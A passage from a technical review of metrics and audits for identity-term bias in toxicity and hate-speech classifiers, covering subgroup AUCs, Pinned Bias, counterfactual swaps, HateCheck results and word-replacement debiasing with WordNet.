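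Pinned AUC scores on the original Wiki Madlibs set don't have this defect, because the set has the same balance of toxic and non-toxic comments for every term, but scores on real comments almost always do. In Civil Comments, 8% of all comments are toxic, compared with 15% of comments that mention men, 23% of those that mention heterosexual people and 28% of those that mention gay or lesbian people. With those proportions, the pairs that would reveal a stereotype about gay people make up only about 10% of the mixed set, so Pinned AUC would mostly reflect other things.

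### Three measures in its place

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, suggest treating the different kinds of pair separately. Let $D_g$ be the texts about a group $g$, and let $D$ now be all other texts, the background. A plus sign marks toxic texts and a minus sign harmless ones.

$$\text{Subgroup AUC} = \text{AUC}(D_g^- + D_g^+)$$

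$$\text{BPSN AUC} = \text{AUC}(D^+ + D_g^-)$$

$$\text{BNSP AUC} = \text{AUC}(D^- + D_g^+)$$

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", and BNSP for "background negative, subgroup positive", where "positive" means toxic.

| Measure | Texts compared | What a low value indicates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Toxic and harmless texts about the group | The classifier can't tell them apart | Scores that are too high or too low for the whole group |
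| BPSN AUC | Harmless texts about the group and toxic background texts | False positives for the group | Toxic texts about the group that score too low |
| BNSP AUC | Toxic texts about the group and harmless background texts | False negatives for the group | Harmless texts about the group that score too high |

Each measure uses only one kind of pair, so adding or removing toxic texts changes its random noise but doesn't systematically raise or lower its value.

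On Wiki Madlibs, version 1 of Perspective had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BNSP AUC of 1.00 for "homosexual", both close to perfect. The BPSN AUC for the same word was 0.43, worse than chance. A harmless sentence containing "homosexual" outscored a toxic background sentence 57% of the time. The BPSN AUC was also low for "gay" (0.57) and "lesbian" (0.67). "Straight" had a much milder problem in the other direction, with a BNSP AUC of 0.94, so toxic sentences about straight people sometimes scored too low.

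These figures also explain the jump that the skewed set produced. For "gay", version 1 had a subgroup AUC of 0.98, a BPSN AUC of 0.57 and a BNSP AUC of 1.00. If the remaining kind of pair has a value of 0.93, the plain average of the four is 0.87, as reported. With the weights of the skewed set, the result is

$$0.23 \times 0.98 + 0.17 \times 0.57 + 0.34 \times 1.00 + 0.26 \times 0.93 \approx 0.90$$

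which is close to the reported 0.91.

Averaging can also make a corrected classifier look better than it is. Jigsaw's Version 6 still scored a harmless "gay" sentence above a toxic background sentence in 16% of pairs, which is a BPSN AUC of 0.84. Yet its Pinned AUC for "gay" on the even set was 0.96, nearly a perfect score.

Subgroup AUC is the easiest of the three to misread. Garg and colleagues point out that a high value doesn't mean a classifier is free of bias, since harmless texts about the group can all score too high as long as the toxic ones score higher still. The same caution applies to *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which reports ROC-AUC by target group for eight language models. The average was highest for LGBTQ+ targets, at 0.69, and lowest for women, at 0.57. These separate figures for each group can't rule out that the models stereotype words such as "gay", but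 they do show that the models were poor at recognising hate against women.

### What all three miss

Suppose harmless texts about one group score 0.3, other harmless texts score 0.1, and every toxic text scores above 0.5. The classifier plainly treats the group differently, yet all three measures equal 1, because no harmless text outscores a toxic one. For such cases, Borkan and colleagues added the average equality gap, which compares texts with the same label. For harmless texts it is

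$$\frac{1}{2} - P(\text{a background text scores higher than a text about the group})$$

It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means that neither side tends to score higher. A matching version covers toxic texts.

For "queer", version 6 of Perspective had a BPSN AUC of 0.98 but a gap of 0.38 on harmless sentences, meaning that a harmless sentence containing "queer" outscored a harmless background sentence 88% of the time. A website's operators might never notice this gap if they chose their threshold well. But if moderators read the highest-scoring comments first, they would tend to see harmless comments containing "queer" before other harmless ones.

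Even the gap doesn't reveal the difference when a group's scores have the same average as the background's but are more spread out. If the scores of toxic and harmless texts still don't overlap, the three AUCs are perfect and the gaps are close to zero. Borkan and colleagues let the user decide whether such a pattern counts as bias.

Fifty terms and three measures make 150 numbers, and people who want to rank classifiers usually want one. Garg and colleagues describe the formula that Jigsaw introduced for this purpose:

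$$0.25 \times \text{AUC} + \sum_{a=1}^{3} 0.25 \times \left(\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} m_{a,t}^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $m_{a,t}$ is the value of measure $a$ for term $t$. A negative $p$ gives the worst terms more influence. With $p=-5$, for instance, BPSN values of 0.43, 0.93 and 0.99 combine to 0.53, while their ordinary average is 0.78. A single badly treated group therefore pulls the score down sharply, though the final number no longer shows which group it is or whether it suffers from false positives or false negatives. Researchers still use the separate measures too. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) applies all three to identity groups defined by gender, race, politics and religion.

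### Templates against real comments

Version 6 scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on all three measures for nearly every term in Wiki Madlibs, which leaves almost no room to detect further improvement. Borkan and colleagues therefore also tested both versions on Civil Comments. About 450,000 of its 1.8 million comments have identity labels, so the researchers could include comments with phrases such as "same-sex marriage", which a search for identity terms would miss.

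The real comments revealed more bias than the templates did. Broadly the same groups did worst, and most of the errors were again harmless comments with high scores. Version 6 was clearly better than version 1 on comments of under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had concentrated its corrections, but the two versions differed much less on comments of all lengths. Because the templates are all short, testing on them alone would have made the corrections look more successful than they were.

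Labels on real comments are less certain than those on templates, and real comments about one group may be harder to judge than those about another. Templates avoid the second problem. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) used sentences from HateCheck, a public suite of hand-written test cases, and changed only the group they named. Four recent language models all had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.953, but changing the group reversed the verdict on 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4 and 0.9% for MiniMax, a difference that overall accuracy barely reflected.

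### The HateBench rerun

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) built *HateBench*, a newer test set, by asking six language models to say good and bad things about 34 identity groups and labelling the 7,838 usable answers by hand. They tested eight classifiers, including Perspective. For Perspective, they used the "identity attack" score instead of the toxicity score, and its F1 score was lowest for texts about gay people (0.667) and highest for texts about Christians (0.933). They also replaced words one at a time with a blank marker and found that "gay" influenced Perspective and two other leading classifiers more than any other word did.

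Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* and reported far worse results. On texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, so about 15% of its flags were right. One of the harmless texts began "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight". All but one of the other classifiers also did badly on this group.

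The example is a real error of the kind a stereotype produces, but the totals can't be right as they stand. The original HateBench contains 138 harmless texts about gay people, and the new collection that Becker's group generated contains 175. Even if Perspective had flagged all of them, that would make only 313 false positives. The other reported false positives may have come from the human-written comments used for comparison, but the researchers don't say so.

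Becker and colleagues noticed that the pattern disappeared when they ran the same analysis on the original study's results. They attribute the difference to their thresholds, which they had chosen to maximise each classifier's F1 score. This seems unlikely to fully explain Perspective's result. Its precision (the share of flags that are right) over the full original dataset was 0.770 in the rerun and 0.774 in the original study. A threshold change that barely altered overall precision could hardly have produced hundreds of extra errors for one group. A counting mistake seems more likely, and the 15% shouldn't be used as an estimate of how Perspective treats texts about gay people. There is little time to check this before Perspective closes.

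The original result is more trustworthy, but it doesn't measure stereotyping directly either. On human-written comments, Shen and colleagues found the opposite order, with Perspective scoring higher on comments about gay people (0.804) than on those about straight people (0.757). An F1 score also combines false positives with false negatives, so a low score could come from either.

A later test on the same texts illustrates this. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 89.6% on texts about religion and 78.3% on texts about sexual orientation. It is tempting to attribute the gap to words like "gay". But the published precision and recall, combined with the number of hateful texts in each group, give these approximate error rates:

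| Subject of the texts | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 6% | 15% |
| Sexual orientation | 8% | 27% |

Most of the gap comes from hateful texts that Llama Guard missed. Among the sexual orientation groups, its F1 score was lowest for texts about straight people, at 63.5%. Making the classifier less sensitive to identity terms could cause it to miss more hateful texts.

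All of these measures also assume that the labels are equally reliable for every group. Becker and colleagues couldn't label their new collection by hand, so they had the language model GPT-5-mini do it. When they tested GPT-5-mini on the original HateBench, it agreed with the human labels 86.4% of the time. It called 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless. Its F1 score was 0.959 for texts about Christians but 0.761 for texts about Black people. If a classifier made the same mistakes as GPT-5-mini, a test set with these labels would count them as correct, and none of the measures would show the bias.

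## Measuring bias with single words and swapped identities

Error rates and AUC measures need a labelled test set for every suspect word, and nobody has written templates like Dixon's for words such as "gimme" or "donkey". An easier test is to run the classifier on each word by itself. Another is to change only the group or person named in a sentence and check whether the score changes.

### Pinned Bias

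Badjatiya and colleagues proposed Pinned Bias, which is the average distance between a classifier's scores for one-word texts and a reference value. For a list $T$ of words,

$$PB = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{w \in T} \left|\,p(\text{hateful} \mid w) - \phi\,\right|$$

where $\phi$ is the reference, or "pinned", value. Lower is better. In $PB_{mean}$, $\phi$ is the mean score of the words on the list. In $PB_{sym}$ it is 0.5, or $1/k$ for a classifier with $k$ classes. In $PB_{asym}$ it is the smaller of 0.5 and the word's own score, so a score above 0.5 counts by its distance from 0.5 and a lower score counts as zero.

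Suppose a classifier gives three harmless words the scores 0.81, 0.50 and 0.10. Their mean is 0.47, so

$$PB_{mean} = \frac{0.34+0.03+0.37}{3} \approx 0.247$$

$$PB_{sym} = \frac{0.31+0+0.40}{3} \approx 0.237 \qquad PB_{asym} = \frac{0.31+0+0}{3} \approx 0.103$$

The three versions can disagree about which classifier is better:

| Classifier | Scores for three harmless words | $PB_{mean}$ | $PB_{sym}$ | $PB_{asym}$ |
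|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.247 | 0.237 | 0.103 |
| B | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| C | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0 | 0.450 | 0 |

Classifier C gives every harmless word a low score, which is what most people would want. It comes last on $PB_{sym}$ and first on $PB_{asym}$. $PB_{mean}$ can't distinguish B from C, because it only measures whether the words get similar scores.

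Something close to case B happened on the Twitter data. For the words that Badjatiya's group found by skewed occurrence, such as "lol", "yo" and "my", the uncorrected classifier had a $PB_{mean}$ of 0.017, while the other two versions of the metric were both 0.437. The classifier gave these words an average score of about 0.94, treating ordinary slang as near-certain hate. $PB_{mean}$ was still almost perfect because the scores were consistent across the words.

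Anyone who has both of the other versions can work out the average score of the words:

$$\text{mean score} = 0.5 + 2\,PB_{asym} - PB_{sym}$$

This is worth doing before interpreting a change. In one of the Wikipedia experiments, a correction reduced $PB_{asym}$ from 0.05 to zero while $PB_{sym}$ rose from 0.21 to 0.37, which only means that the words' average score fell from 0.39 to 0.13.

Badjatiya and colleagues mostly judge their corrections by $PB_{asym}$. They argue that a score of 0.70 for a word is worse than a score of 0.30, and that high scores should be penalised much more than low ones. But their formula gives low scores no penalty, so $PB_{asym}$ can't detect a stereotype that makes a word look harmless.

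### Problems with scoring one word

The choice of 0.5 assumes that a word without a sentence is no evidence either way, so an ideal classifier would be undecided. But an undecided classifier should give a score of 0.5 only if hateful and harmless texts are equally common. About one in ten of the Wikipedia comments is toxic, so a well-calibrated classifier that had learned nothing about "sikh" should give it roughly 0.1. A score of 0.5 would mean that the classifier treats the word as raising the odds of toxicity about ninefold. On the Twitter data, where 83% of the tweets count as hateful, the score for an uninformative word should be 0.83.

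*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) shows how misleading 0.5 can be as a reference point. It reports on a toxicity classifier corrected in two ways. The first version replaced every identity term with the same marker, which scored 0.54 on its own. The second was penalised during training for scoring a sentence differently when its identity term was swapped, and it scored single identity terms at 0.12 on average. $PB_{sym}$ would be about 0.04 for the first version and 0.38 for the second, so the first looks far better. Yet the first gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.61, while the second gave it 0.14. $PB_{asym}$ ranks the two correctly, but 0.04 still looks negligible for a classifier that would flag this sentence at a threshold of 0.5.

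In this case, the one-word scores were close to the scores for a four-word sentence, but they may predict the scores of longer comments less well.

Averaging over a list also hides the scores of individual words. Badjatiya and colleagues claim that their classifier isn't biased towards the hand-picked identity terms because its $PB_{asym}$ is low, at 0.0144 for 50 words. But a long list makes a low average easier to get. The total excess over 0.5 is 50 × 0.0144 = 0.72, so "gay" and "homosexual" could each score 0.86 if the other 48 words scored 0.5 or less.

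The measure becomes circular when the words come from the single-word test, which relies on the same scores. An uncorrected classifier is bound to do badly on such a list, and a correction that lowers the scores of lone words will look like a success even if whole sentences score as high as before. Words that score highest by chance in one training run will also tend to score lower in the next without any correction. Badjatiya's group averaged the uncorrected classifier over ten runs, which helps with this last problem but not with the others.

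Still, Pinned Bias is a good first check. Testing 50 words takes 50 queries, compared with about 77,000 for Wiki Madlibs. The test requires no labels, and each new slang word adds only one query. The results would be more informative if researchers published every word's score alongside the average and then tested the worst-scoring words in real sentences.

### Counterfactual token fairness

Garg, Perot and colleagues started from a pair of sentences. Their uncorrected classifier gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. They call a classifier $f$ fair in this respect if such swaps hardly matter:

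$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every text } x \text{ and every } x' \in \Phi(x)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the set of texts made by exchanging an identity term in $x$ for another one, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference that the user will accept. This is counterfactual token fairness. The matching measure is the average difference,

$$\text{gap}(x) = \frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|}\sum_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |f(x) - f(x')|$$

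which they then average over all texts that contain an identity term.

The same classifier gave the sentence 0.28 with "Jewish", 0.46 with "Muslim" and 0.04 with "Christian". Over these five versions, the gap for "gay" is (0.96 + 0.70 + 0.52 + 0.94) / 4 = 0.78. The gap for "straight" is 0.42, although its score of 0.02 is correct. The measure shows that the versions differ, but someone has to look at the scores to see which are wrong.

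The average gap was 0.140 on harmless comments of up to ten words from an internet forum. It was 0.180 on harmless template sentences but only 0.061 on toxic ones, probably because their other words had already pushed the score close to the maximum. The gap was 0.241 on real toxic comments, but part of that may be legitimate. A good classifier should score "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differently, because only the first is an insult. Garg, Perot and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and focus on harmless comments to avoid most of them, though a harmless comment about "black power" can still become toxic when the phrase is changed to "white power".

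Swapping single words also produces odd sentences when a word has several meanings, as "black" does, and it can't turn "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to temple".

A classifier can have a gap of zero and still have stereotypes. The version that replaced all identity terms with one marker had a gap of zero on the terms it covered, and it scored both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.61. The correction had removed the difference partly by raising the score of the second sentence. Like the equality differences, counterfactual token fairness doesn't detect a bias that affects every group equally.

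### Swapping names

Badjatiya's comparison of "kat is a woman" with "alice is a woman" is a name substitution test with one sentence. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* describes the same test on a larger scale, using comments that needed no labels. The researchers took 1,000 comments from each of four sources, including Reddit and a fitness forum, and replaced a pronoun such as "he" or "her" with the names of controversial public figures.

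One toxicity classifier scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90, "I hate Katy Perry" at 0.80 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. When only the name changed, a typical comment's highest and lowest scores differed by 0.10 to 0.12. Scores changed most for comments with few other signs of toxicity.

Differences of this size can change decisions. If $A$ is the set of comments that the classifier flags with the original pronoun and $B$ the set that it flags with a given name, the researchers measure

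$$1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

and average it over the names. The result was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. They take this to mean that roughly 10–40% of the comments labelled toxic could change label, which is somewhat too high. If the name leaves the number of flags unchanged, a value of 0.40 means that 25% of the flagged comments lose their flag and the same number of other comments gain one.

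Names can also carry meaning. A classifier should score "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" differently, so a difference between one pair of sentences is weak evidence of bias. The evidence is much stronger if a name raises the score across a thousand varied comments.

### HateCheck

*HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) combines swapped identities with human labels. It has 3,728 short English test cases, divided into 29 functional tests that each check one specific ability. Eighteen tests contain hate, for example threats, slurs or misspelled abuse. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble it, such as "I love immigrants", which is paired with "I hate immigrants". To choose the tests, the researchers reviewed earlier studies and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate. Five annotators judged every case. If fewer than four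 agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the case and everything else made from the same template.

Most cases come from templates that name each of seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The researchers tested the suite on two BERT classifiers, one trained on the Davidson tweets and one on the Founta tweets, and on Perspective's "identity attack" score as of December 2020.

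| Percentage judged correctly | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 |
| Neutral statements that name a group | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 |
| Positive statements that name a group | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 |
| Identity templates about women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 |
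| Identity templates about each other group | 69.1–73.9 | 37.1–74.3 | 79.6–80.8 |

The Davidson classifier showed the familiar stereotype by labelling most harmless sentences that named a group as hateful. But it also missed much of the hate against women. Of the 421 identity templates, 325 are hateful, and the classifier was right about only 147 of the versions about women. Even if all 147 were hateful, it missed 178 of the 325 hateful statements about women, or about 55%. The labels are a likely cause, since Davidson's crowd workers were lenient about sexist slurs and Röttger's group counted "offensive" as not hateful.

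Perspective treated all seven groups almost identically, yet it got barely half of the positive statements right.

HateCheck is better at finding faults in a classifier than at ruling them out. Its test cases average nine words, so a classifier that passes them may still fail on longer or messier text.

Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, used 333 of the templates to measure changes in score. They subtracted the median score of each template's seven versions from the score of each version, then averaged the differences for each group. All the classifiers they tested gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to those about women and disabled people. The largest shift, an increase of 33.9 points for Black people, came from a classifier its makers had trained to reduce bias. The larger version of Llama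 Guard 3 was less affected than the smaller one.

These shifts seem to predict errors on other text. Jin and colleagues subtracted each group's shift from Perspective's scores on a separate set of more natural sentences, written by GPT-3.5. Perspective then caught 78% of the hateful texts about women, up from 62%, and its precision for that group fell only from 98% to 95%.

### The November 2026 audit

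*Same Sentence, Different Construct* applies the identity swap to four large language models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The researchers used all 421 HateCheck templates (325 hateful and 96 harmless) that exist in identical form for the seven groups, which makes 2,947 sentences. They asked each model for a label, a confidence value and a short reason.

Their main measure is the excess error for a group $g$,

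$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left(e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h \neq g} e_{th}\right)$$

where $T$ is the set of templates and $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model misjudges template $t$ when it names group $g$, and 0 otherwise. If a model misses a hateful sentence only in the version about women, the sentence adds 1 to the sum for women and takes 1/6 from the sum for every other group. If it misses all seven versions, the sentence adds nothing. A sentence that is simply hard therefore doesn't count as bias. The researchers computed the measure separately for hateful templates, where errors are misses, and for harmless ones, where errors are false positives.

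| Model | Balanced accuracy, all of HateCheck | Excess misses for women (points) | Excess false positives for women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 | −1.2 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 | −0.3 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful cases and its accuracy on harmless ones. All four models have excellent balanced accuracy, and MiniMax, which has the lowest, also has the smallest gap for women. Hy4 missed roughly one in ten hateful statements about women, compared with an average of one or two in a hundred for the other groups. The 95% confidence interval for this excess is 5.4 to 11.2 points for Hy4 and 2.3 to 6.6 points for DeepSeek, so neither is likely to be due to chance. Hy4 also had 2.9 points of excess misses for immigrants.

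The models' stated reasons differed by group. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as a personal dislike of one individual, but it labelled the same sentence about trans people hate speech. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women but caught others, it described the version about women as personal or as not attacking a group, but cited protected status for at least one other group. The same was true of 9 of DeepSeek's 16 such templates. These counts come from a program that sorted the reasons by matching phrases, and a stated reason may not be what produced the label.

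Some of these pairs may be asymmetric counterfactuals. "I really am just going to murder that woman" could be a threat against someone who happens to be a woman, whereas people seldom mention that someone is trans unless it matters to them. HateCheck labels both versions as hateful, but a reader might reasonably disagree about the first. This can't explain the whole gap, because Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening". All four models also labelled some purely personal abuse, such as "You are human garbage", as hate speech.

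The researchers then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the excess misses for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 points for DeepSeek, and neither change was statistically significant. The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. For some of the new errors, Hy4's explanation was that immigrants were not on the list.

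False positives showed a different pattern. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless cases about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. At least part of this gap seems to come from the choice of test cases rather than a stereotype, because 8 of the 13 errors were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On identical sentences, GLM's excess fell to 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8, and most of the other differences between groups also shrank towards zero. With only 96 harmless templates, each one is worth about one point, so the test could easily miss a small bias.

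### What the audit changes

Research on word stereotypes has mostly dealt with words that make harmless text look hateful. In these four models, naming a group seldom has that effect, at least in short and simple sentences. The clearest remaining bias is that some models label hateful sentences as harmless because the sentences are about women. The single-word test and $PB_{asym}$ can't detect this. A correction that makes a classifier react less to identity terms could cause more of these errors, since the models' explanations suggest that they already fail to treat "women" as a protected group.

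The audit describes a bias that has persisted since the first HateCheck study. The direction is the same, but the bias is now much smaller. The Davidson classifier missed more than half of the hateful statements about women, while Hy4, the worst of the four, missed about a tenth.

All four models come from providers based in China, and the researchers tested them in English with one basic prompt. HateCheck has been public for years, so its sentences may be in the models' training data, which would make their accuracy look better than it is.

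### Other recent audits

Commercial moderation services were still biased by identity words in 2024. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five services, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. They replaced 34 words for marginalised groups with words for dominant groups in about 25,700 template sentences and 9,200 real posts. Text containing "gay" scored an average of 0.24 higher than the same text with the counterpart word. The differences were generally larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, and OpenAI's service seemed the least biased.

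They also read a sample of the false positives from two datasets. In 27% of the sample for Microsoft's service and 6% for Perspective, the sentence was neutral and only the group's name seemed to have caused the flag. The results for the four language models therefore don't show that this kind of false positive has disappeared everywhere. Missed hate was also a serious problem. On a set of mostly implicit hate speech, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones.

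In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million generated sentences about 125 groups. For the same hateful sentences about "woke people", average scores ranged from 0.42 for OpenAI's moderation service to 0.94 for Mistral's. That range overstates the disagreement because the systems don't share a scale. Mistral's service averaged 0.94 across all groups, so its score for "woke people" was typical. Comparing groups within one system is safer. OpenAI's service averaged 0.81 for Christians, about twice its score for "woke people". That difference may be correct, because most definitions of hate speech cover attacks based on religion but not on political attitudes.

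The systems also differed in how they handled slurs in positive sentences. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where Fasching and Lelkes work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence that called the group "great people", while other systems classified the sentence by its overall sentiment.

Whether a slur is hateful can depend on who says it, and swapping the target's identity cannot test this. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) varied the speaker's identity instead. Language models changed their labels more often for some ethnicities than for others, and larger models changed them less often.

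*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general language models and four moderation systems on 300 posts containing one of three reclaimed slurs, labelled by members of the affected communities. No system reliably agreed with the communities, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. Similarly, the definition of hate speech had done little for women in the HateCheck audit.

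The comparison is rough, because Chance and Chang counted any "unsafe" label from Llama Guard as classifying the slur as derogatory, even if something else in the post had triggered it. The task may also be impossible to perform perfectly from the text alone, because the annotators judged each post assuming its author belonged to the group, and a moderation system usually doesn't have that information.

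## Replacing words with more general ones in the training data

Badjatiya and colleagues propose a two-stage framework. They first list the bias-sensitive words. In the second stage, a program replaces those words in the training texts with something more general, without changing the labels. The researchers then train a new classifier on the edited texts.

The paper's example is "That Indian guy is an idiot and he owns a Ferrari". With one tag for nationalities and another for cars, it becomes "That NATIONALITY guy is an idiot and he owns a CAR". This keeps the insult but prevents the new classifier from using the man's specific nationality or car, neither of which should be needed to decide whether the sentence is abusive.

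Let $g$ be the replacement program and $f$ the classifier. If two texts $x$ and $x'$ differ only in words that get the same replacement, then

$$g(x) = g(x') \;\Rightarrow\; f(g(x)) = f(g(x'))$$

If replacement turns "an Indian guy" and "a Canadian guy" into the same text, both get exactly the same score, whatever the classifier has learned, so the counterfactual gap between them is zero. But if one of two texts made identical this way is hateful and the other is harmless, the classifier has to get one of them wrong. A good replacement method therefore merges words only when the difference between them shouldn't affect the label. Badjatiya and colleagues tried five replacement methods.

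### Grammatical tags and name tags

The simplest method replaces each listed word with its part of speech and leaves other words unchanged. "He hit the donkey" becomes "he hit the NOUN", and "he is a Sikh" becomes "he is a NOUN". The researchers used spaCy, an open-source language library. According to its *Get started* guide, spaCy's tagger assigns word types such as verb or noun.

The tag NOUN therefore appears only where a listed word used to be. If the list comes from skewed occurrence, every word on it appears mostly in hateful texts, so the tag will too. The classifier will treat "nerd" and "donkey" alike, but it may learn that NOUN is a sign of hate and wrongly count both words as evidence of it.

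The second method replaces words on the list with named-entity tags, which mark the names of people, companies, places and so on. For example, if "kat" and "alice" are both on the list and spaCy recognises them as people's names, "kat is a woman" and "alice is a woman" both become "PERSON is a woman", and the difference in their scores disappears.

The nationality and car tags in the Ferrari sentence are idealised. The technical publisher O'Reilly's list of spaCy's entity types includes NORP, for nationalities and religious or political groups, and PRODUCT, for objects, vehicles and foods. The real output would be closer to "That NORP guy is an idiot and he owns a PRODUCT", unless spaCy tagged Ferrari as a company.

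A bigger limitation is that most stereotyped words aren't names. "Gay", "woman", "nerd" and "donkey" have no entity type, so this method has nothing to replace them with. It would also miss nearly all the slang on the Twitter lists.

### Random neighbours

The third method replaces words with other ordinary words. For each listed word, the program builds a set containing the word itself and the K words with the closest embeddings. It then replaces each occurrence of the listed word with a random member of the set.

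*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists "American", "Australian", "Britain", "European" and "England" as the nearest neighbours of "British" in GloVe, the embeddings that Badjatiya's group used for their classifiers. With K set to 5, about a sixth of the instances of "British guys" in the training data would stay unchanged. Some would become "American guys" and others "England guys", which still refers to nationality.

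Opposites are a more serious problem. The neighbours of "east" include "west", and those of "expensive" include "cheaper", because people use such words in similar contexts. "Lovin" is on one of the Twitter lists. If one of its neighbours means the opposite, the replacement reverses the meaning of a tweet but leaves its label unchanged.

Mrkšić and colleagues devised a way to adjust embeddings so that synonyms move together and opposites move apart. After the adjustment, the neighbours of "British" were "Brits", "London", "BBC", "UK" and "Britain". This is an improvement for most purposes, but probably not here, where the aim is to group "British" with other nationalities.

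Random replacement also does little to weaken the association between a word and toxicity. Suppose "gay" appears in 500 training comments, 290 of them toxic, and K is 4. After the replacement, "gay" appears in about 100 comments, about 58 of them toxic, so its toxic share is still 58%. That share falls only if "gay" also replaces other listed words with lower toxic shares. A neighbour that had 100 comments, 10 of them toxic, now has 200 with 68 toxic, so its share rises from 10% to 34%. This movement of the learned association from the replaced word to its replacement is called bias shift.

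### Broader categories from WordNet

The fourth method uses WordNet, a lexical database that Princeton University started in 1985. WordNet groups words into synsets, sets of words that share one meaning. For example, "gay" and "homosexual" share a synset, which wordnet.dk lists as *gay • homophile • homosexual*. A word with several meanings belongs to several synsets. Each noun synset links to at least one hypernym, or broader category, and every chain of links ends at "entity".

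For a listed word, the program works roughly as follows:

1. It looks the word up in WordNet. If the word is missing, the program corrects the spelling and tries again.
2. It climbs to a starting level, which the researchers set anywhere from 0 to 5. Level 0 is the word's own synset, level 1 is the category above it, and so on.
3. It checks all the synsets at that level for a word that already occurs in the training texts. If it finds one, it uses it as the replacement. If several would do, it picks one at random.
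4. If it finds none, it moves up one level and checks again.

Steps 3 and 4 are a breadth-first search, so the program checks everything at one distance before going further. It finds the lowest category, at or above the starting level, for which the training texts already have a word.

It matters that the replacement is already in use. Suppose that, besides the same 500 comments with "gay", there are 100 with "muslim", 19 of them toxic, and 2,000 with "person", 200 of them toxic. For simplicity, suppose also that no comment contains two of the words.

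| Word in the training text | Comments | Toxic | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gay" | 500 | 290 | 58% |
| "muslim" | 100 | 19 | 19% |
| "person" | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| A new tag that replaces "gay" and "muslim" | 600 | 309 | 52% |
| "person", after it replaces "gay" and "muslim" | 2,600 | 509 | 20% |

The new tag hardly helps gay people and makes things much worse for Muslims. "Person" works better because it already appears in 1,800 harmless comments. Some bias still shifts to "person", whose toxic share doubles, but that share remains far below the original figure for "gay".

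### What the program chose

Badjatiya and colleagues published the replacements for eight words from the hand-made list. Seven are below, and the eighth, "homosexual", has the same replacements as "gay".

| Word | Replacements as the starting level rises from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|
| sikh | disciple, follower, person, cause, entity |
| muslim | person, cause, entity |
| latino | inhabitant, person, cause, entity |
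| gay | homosexual, person, cause, entity, object |
| queer | a slur for gay men, homosexual, person, cause, entity |
| straight | homosexual, person, cause, collection, entity, object |
| deaf | deaf, people, group, abstraction, entity |

Most rows have fewer than six words, apparently because neighbouring levels can lead to the same word. For example, the next category up from "Muslim" is "religious person", according to HyperDic's *Muslim* entry, which displays WordNet's data. The program probably skipped this and went on to "person" because its vocabulary consists of single words.

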